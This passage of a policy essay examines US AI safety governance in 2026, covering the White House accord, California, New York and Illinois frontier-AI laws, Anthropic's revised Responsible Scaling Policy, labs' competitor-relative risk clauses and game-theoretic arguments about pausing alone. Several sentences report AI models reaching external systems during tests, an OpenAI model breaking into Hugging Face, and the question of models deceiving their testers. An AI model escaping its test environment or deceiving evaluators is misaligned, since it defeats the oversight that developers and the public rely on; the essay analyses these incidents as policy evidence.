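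The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties and has no penalties. It doesn't require a company to withhold any capability, slow its research or delay a release if an auditor finds a fault. The companies have promised outside auditors from the start, which Responsible Care's members did not. But auditors made no clear difference to pollution under Responsible Care.

One company's restraint doesn't seem to have led to the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached external systems during tests.

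The accord fits the theory of pre-emption quite well. The threat of regulation had grown, the biggest developers acted together, and the president praised their "tremendous self-policing" while resisting calls for new rules. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary measures reduced support for regulation most under conditions close to these.

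But the administration had already ruled out compulsory licensing in June, so the accord may not have prevented any federal rule that was otherwise coming. The accord also says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

Amodei was already campaigning for something much stricter. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for compulsory testing of powerful models by qualified outsiders in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He compared this with how America regulates aircraft, and used Mythos Preview as his main evidence that the danger had arrived.

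In the pre-emption model, firms always lobby for weaker rules, so the model doesn't explain a company that asks for stronger ones. DuPont's history explains such a company better. Anthropic already pays for a lot of testing, and a law requiring it would make competitors pay too. Amodei may also sincerely believe that the testing is necessary. No such federal law exists yet.

### What the state laws require

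The states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The legislature noted in the law that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently. This is the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming a legal duty, and the practice began with Anthropic's policy in 2023.

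SB 53 also makes a company liable for breaking its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a lab's framework says it won't sell a model with a certain level of hacking skill without certain safeguards, doing so could be illegal. The lab can change the framework, though, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty therefore discourages labs from breaking their commitments, but it also gives them a reason to make weaker ones.

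New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law will make outside review compulsory for the developers it covers. Anthropic now arranges such a review with METR voluntarily, and the accord's signatories have promised one.

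| Measure | Legal force | Limit on releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | None |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Binding on Anthropic only | Barred foreign nationals |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Only what the company's own framework sets |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No direct limit |
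| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027; audits from 2028 | No direct limit |

Legislators have tried to limit releases directly. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but the state removed it when rewriting the act to resemble the law California later enacted. The provisions that survived mostly require what leading labs already did.

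That could mean that voluntary frameworks reduced the pressure on legislators, who settled for writing existing practice into law. But the industry also lobbied hard against both bans, and Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out large models regardless of how people used them. Without the voluntary frameworks, the states might have passed something stricter, or they might have had no template for a law and passed nothing.

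Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three state laws. Its restraint with Mythos came too late to influence the California and New York laws, which governors signed in 2025, and Illinois's bill was already under way. The company influenced these laws by lobbying and publishing its policies, neither of which required it to give up a sale.

The new duties may not last either. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at protecting AI companies from "varying State laws", and Congress could replace the state laws with a weaker national one. Supporters of the weaker law could then cite the accord to argue that the companies are already doing enough.

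## Should a firm hold back only if its rivals do?

No American law sets a general limit on releasing a powerful model, so each lab decides what to promise. It can promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals do, or only if they hold back too. The leading labs have moved towards conditional promises since 2023, and Anthropic gave the fullest explanation for doing so when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

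### How Anthropic's promise changed

The 2023 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Even that version made an exception for what rivals did. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the exception originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

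On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective-action problem, because the total danger depends on every developer. If one lab paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful labs would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this scenario had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

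The new policy still makes some promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as keeping Anthropic's existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. But stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now only recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, describe this as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were lax, but now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

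They also report that Anthropic made the change partly because the old policy gave it an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a danger threshold. An announcement could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead. In it, the company must say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if withdrawing the model would make little difference because of rivals' models. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

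Anthropic can still hold back on its own. On April 2, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, even if its policy did not require it. Five days later it announced its best-known act of restraint, withholding Claude Mythos Preview. It had never promised to do this, since none of the policy's danger thresholds concerned hacking.

### When does Anthropic still promise to wait?

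An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. That version took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

| Situation | What Anthropic must believe | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
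| Careful rivals | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| A rival's better safeguard | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

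"Highly capable" here means roughly able to double the pace of AI progress. Most models a lab might want to withhold, including one that is very good at hacking, can't do that.

The appendix requires no delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless. That may be the most common situation, because leads are short and one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match careful ones. If each of five competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of having strong safety measures, the chance that all five had them would be only 33 percent.

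The promise about a clear lead can also expire before the safety work is finished. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to make a model safe, it would wait until its lead was no longer significant, and could then continue development with the safety work incomplete. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

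### What the other labs' policies allow

Other labs also compare their risks with their rivals'. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) looked at the 13 safety frameworks that organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, including Anthropic's at the time, referred openly or by implication to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

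| Company | What it compares its model with | What the comparison allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Weaker safeguards, if overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with weaker security | Weaker security, if its own model's capabilities are not meaningfully different |
| Meta | What would happen without this particular model | A rating below "critical", if the catastrophe could happen anyway |
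| Microsoft | Available tools, including open-weight models | Counting only the capability its model adds |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, which may include other models | Counting only a substantial improvement |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before weakening its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than that rival and share information to support its claim.

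Meta's test could excuse every company that poses the same risk. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and either model would be enough to help a terrorist build a weapon. Each company can truthfully say that the attack could happen without its model, so neither model counts as critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, and they give a similar example from the law. A worker was employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

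They also note that this kind of comparison is unusual in other industries. An aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### What a lab would have to show

According to Williams and colleagues, before a company can credibly use such a clause, it must establish that the rival's model has crossed the danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than the company's, and that relaxing the company's safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

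All three are hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not say for certain whether the model had crossed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. A rival may keep some of its safeguards secret, so a company that looks only at public information will tend to underestimate them. No framework specifies how large an increase in total risk would be "meaningful".

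For deliberate misuse, total risk stays the same only if misusers know about the rival's less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely to, because two models may have complementary strengths. A company that relies on such a clause is claiming that r·k in the replacement formula is close to 1, usually without evidence about where misusers go.

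The argument is weaker still for harms that depend on how many people use a product, such as bad medical advice, because a second company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own users as well. The argument may be weakest for loss of control. If each model has a 1 percent chance of escaping and causing a disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of three models does so is about 3 percent.

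### How three careful firms can become careless together

Small failures can add up even if every firm acts in good faith. Suppose three firms each face 1,000 attempts at misuse a year, and each blocks 95 percent of them. Fifty attempts succeed at each firm, for a total of 150.

One firm wrongly concludes that a rival has relaxed its filters, so it relaxes its own to block 94 percent of attempts. Ten more attempts succeed, which raises the total by less than 7 percent. The other two firms notice that they are now stricter than a competitor and relax their filters to match, and each lets ten more attempts succeed. All three firms now block the same share, so a firm comparing itself with its rivals would see nothing wrong, but the total has risen to 180 successful attempts.

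After five such rounds, each firm blocks 90 percent and 300 attempts succeed, twice as many as at the start. No single step raised the number by more than 7 percent. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warn that safeguards could also collapse quickly if one firm abandoned them and the rest followed.

OpenAI's condition would slow the decline. If every firm had to stay more protective than the rival it cited, and judged that rival correctly, the least careful firm could never use the clause. But mistakes about rivals' safeguards could still lower standards.

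In the same example, the clause would be harmless if misusers all knew which model had the weakest filter and could switch to it without difficulty. As soon as one firm dropped to 94 percent, all 3,000 attempts would go to its model, and 180 would succeed even if the other two firms kept their stricter filters. Those two firms could therefore relax their filters to 94 percent without adding to the harm.

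### The case for waiting for others

The strongest argument for conditional restraint is that when a careful lab stops, the lab that takes over may have weaker safeguards and less interest in finding its models' faults. The careful lab would also have less money, fewer good researchers and no access to the strongest models, which may be dangerous in ways that weaker ones are not. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up.

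Anthropic conceded that a lab could pause alone immediately, while a joint pause would need several labs in several countries to agree on terms and check that everyone had stopped. Labs would be tempted to continue in secret, because any that did could take the lead. Anthropic still thought a lone pause would achieve much less than a joint one, since it would mainly change who leads.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways for a developer to slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", which means using its head start for safety work without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it. Burning a lead gives the developer only as much time as its head start, which may be short if everyone is racing. Dropping out leaves the world exposed to whatever the remaining developers do.

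In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) adds that a lab can influence its rivals through a "Race to the Top", in which a successful lab makes safety practices attractive to them. When new recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits from it.

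A conditional promise may also be more honest. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused when necessary, which it thought would be harmful. It could have kept the promise and relied on the exception, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They initially disliked the new policy but came to prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

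### The labs' staff ask for a way to slow down together

Many people inside the labs want the conditions for a joint slowdown to exist. On July 28, 2026, they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement.

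The statement asks the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. It says each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, but it doesn't claim that doing so would be useless.

Support varied a lot between companies. By that evening, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind, according to a count in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The percentages are approximate because the employee totals came from LinkedIn. Elon Musk's xAI was absent, which matters because a conditional promise can depend on the least willing rival.

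Mowshowitz thinks the statement went about as far as it could without losing important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought it was too mild. He said that if engineers were arguing over whether a bridge's chance of disaster was 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, somebody would close it immediately.

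Some politicians want the labs to act without waiting for the federal government. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, who called on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. Felstead's work on antitrust suggests that a formal pact to stop releasing products could get the labs into legal trouble.

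### The case against waiting

A company's promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company can publish the new text on the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8. Most of the later changes were small, and one strengthened oversight by letting the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

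But the July version also revised the threshold for a "highly capable" model, which determines when the promises about competitors apply. Anthropic now says the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would be without them, but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady. It argues that such a steady trend might well continue rather than accelerate. Whether or not that is right, the company is changing when its own commitments apply.

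Anthropic also judges whether it has a lead, whether its rivals are careful and whether its own safeguards match theirs. A lab under commercial pressure has an incentive to decide that a competitor is close behind. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic let many people believe its old promise was binding, and that some of those people now trust its other commitments less.

The February change also removed a way to signal danger. A pause by a leading lab would show that it took the danger seriously enough to lose money, and Williams and Freund think this might push others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway.

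Some critics dispute the claim that a careful lab must stay in front. They argue that if making advanced AI safe is fairly easy, any leading lab will do it, because no company wants to lose control of its own product. If it is extremely hard, they say, it doesn't matter which lab leads, because any of them would fail. The critics leave out the cases in between, where a careful lab might succeed and a careless one might not. Anthropic's argument depends on those cases being likely.

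A firm that stays in the race also speeds it up. Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field", although he thinks the benefits of influence outweigh this. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in October 2026 and urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. If a lab's most careful employees take that advice, the lab can't easily claim that the world needs it as a careful competitor.

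Mowshowitz takes a position between the two sides. Before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, he thought it was too early to force the labs to slow down, partly because the tools for doing so were poor. But he thought every lab was spending far too little on making its models safe, and that spending more would benefit the lab itself, even if its models improved a little more slowly. If he is right, a lab has reason to spend more on safety even if its rivals don't agree to do the same.

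### Labs have since slowed down alone

Two labs have now shown that some unilateral restraint is possible. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a pause in parts of OpenAI's work on its strongest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing the break-in, so the pause evidently didn't stop it from competing. But OpenAI was responding to a failure of its own security, and much of the work on Astra may already have been finished.

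On November 30 Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next frontier model by six weeks to develop better protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. In his essay Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said the industry had to slow down. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI development, and described Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral.

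Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short delay need not damage a company. The rise also makes the delay a less convincing signal of caution, because a careless company would copy a step that raised its share price.

Neither case tests the claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe. Both were short, and Anthropic's announcement concerned holding back a release, which is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping research while rivals continue.

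### Which facts divide the two sides?

An example from Carlsmith helps separate the disagreements. Two countries can race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If your country rushes and wins, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent. If the rival rushes and wins, it is 60 percent. If neither rushes, it is 10 percent.

Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on how much each country wants to win. Suppose survival is worth 100 points to your country if it leads, 50 if the rival leads and 75 if they share power. Extinction is worth nothing, and if both rush, each has an even chance of getting there first. Your country can then expect these scores:

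| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 35 | 50 |
| You hold back | 20 | 67.5 |

Your best choice is to do whatever the rival does. This is a "stag hunt", in which cooperating is the best choice if each side expects the other to cooperate. Some of the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are in this position. In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing would be better whatever the rival did. With these numbers, holding back is better if the rival is more than 46 percent likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that assuming the rival will rush can therefore be self-fulfilling.

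Whether a firm should hold back only if its rivals do depends heavily on how much it matters who wins. If your country cared only about survival and gave 100 points to every outcome in which the world survives, it should hold back if there were more than an 11 percent chance that the rival would hold back too. Amodei's main reason for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a reason to worry about China, but a much weaker reason for one American company to keep up with another.

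The sides also disagree about how much safer the careful competitor is. If the rival will rush regardless, joining the race cuts the risk of extinction from 60 percent to an average of 55, because your country might get there first. But if your presence makes both sides hurry enough to add more than five points to the risk, the world would be safer without you in the race. Nobody has measured either effect for real labs. In Gan's model, a lab that almost stops achieves 27 percent of the benefit of a common rule, but the model's three labs are equally careful, so no careless rival can take the lead.

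The case for holding back alone also depends on whether the danger ends when one developer finishes. Suppose both countries go on to build superintelligence, and their chances of failure are independent. If both rush, the risk of extinction is 80 percent, but if only the rival builds it, the risk is 60 percent. Holding back would then reduce that risk even if the rival went ahead.

The argument for holding back only if rivals do assumes that a lab loses most of its influence when it falls behind, but Amodei himself says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a lab that isn't leading. When Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, many people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the strongest model, but other labs still borrowed from the framework.

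The claim about safety research is harder to judge. Carlsmith notes that a lab that dropped out could still do research for everyone's benefit, and could probably devote more of its resources to it. Anthropic says that a lab in that position would lose its ability to do such research. They may have different kinds of research in mind. A lab could use last year's system to develop a new way of monitoring models, but researchers need access to the newest model to find out whether it deceives its testers.
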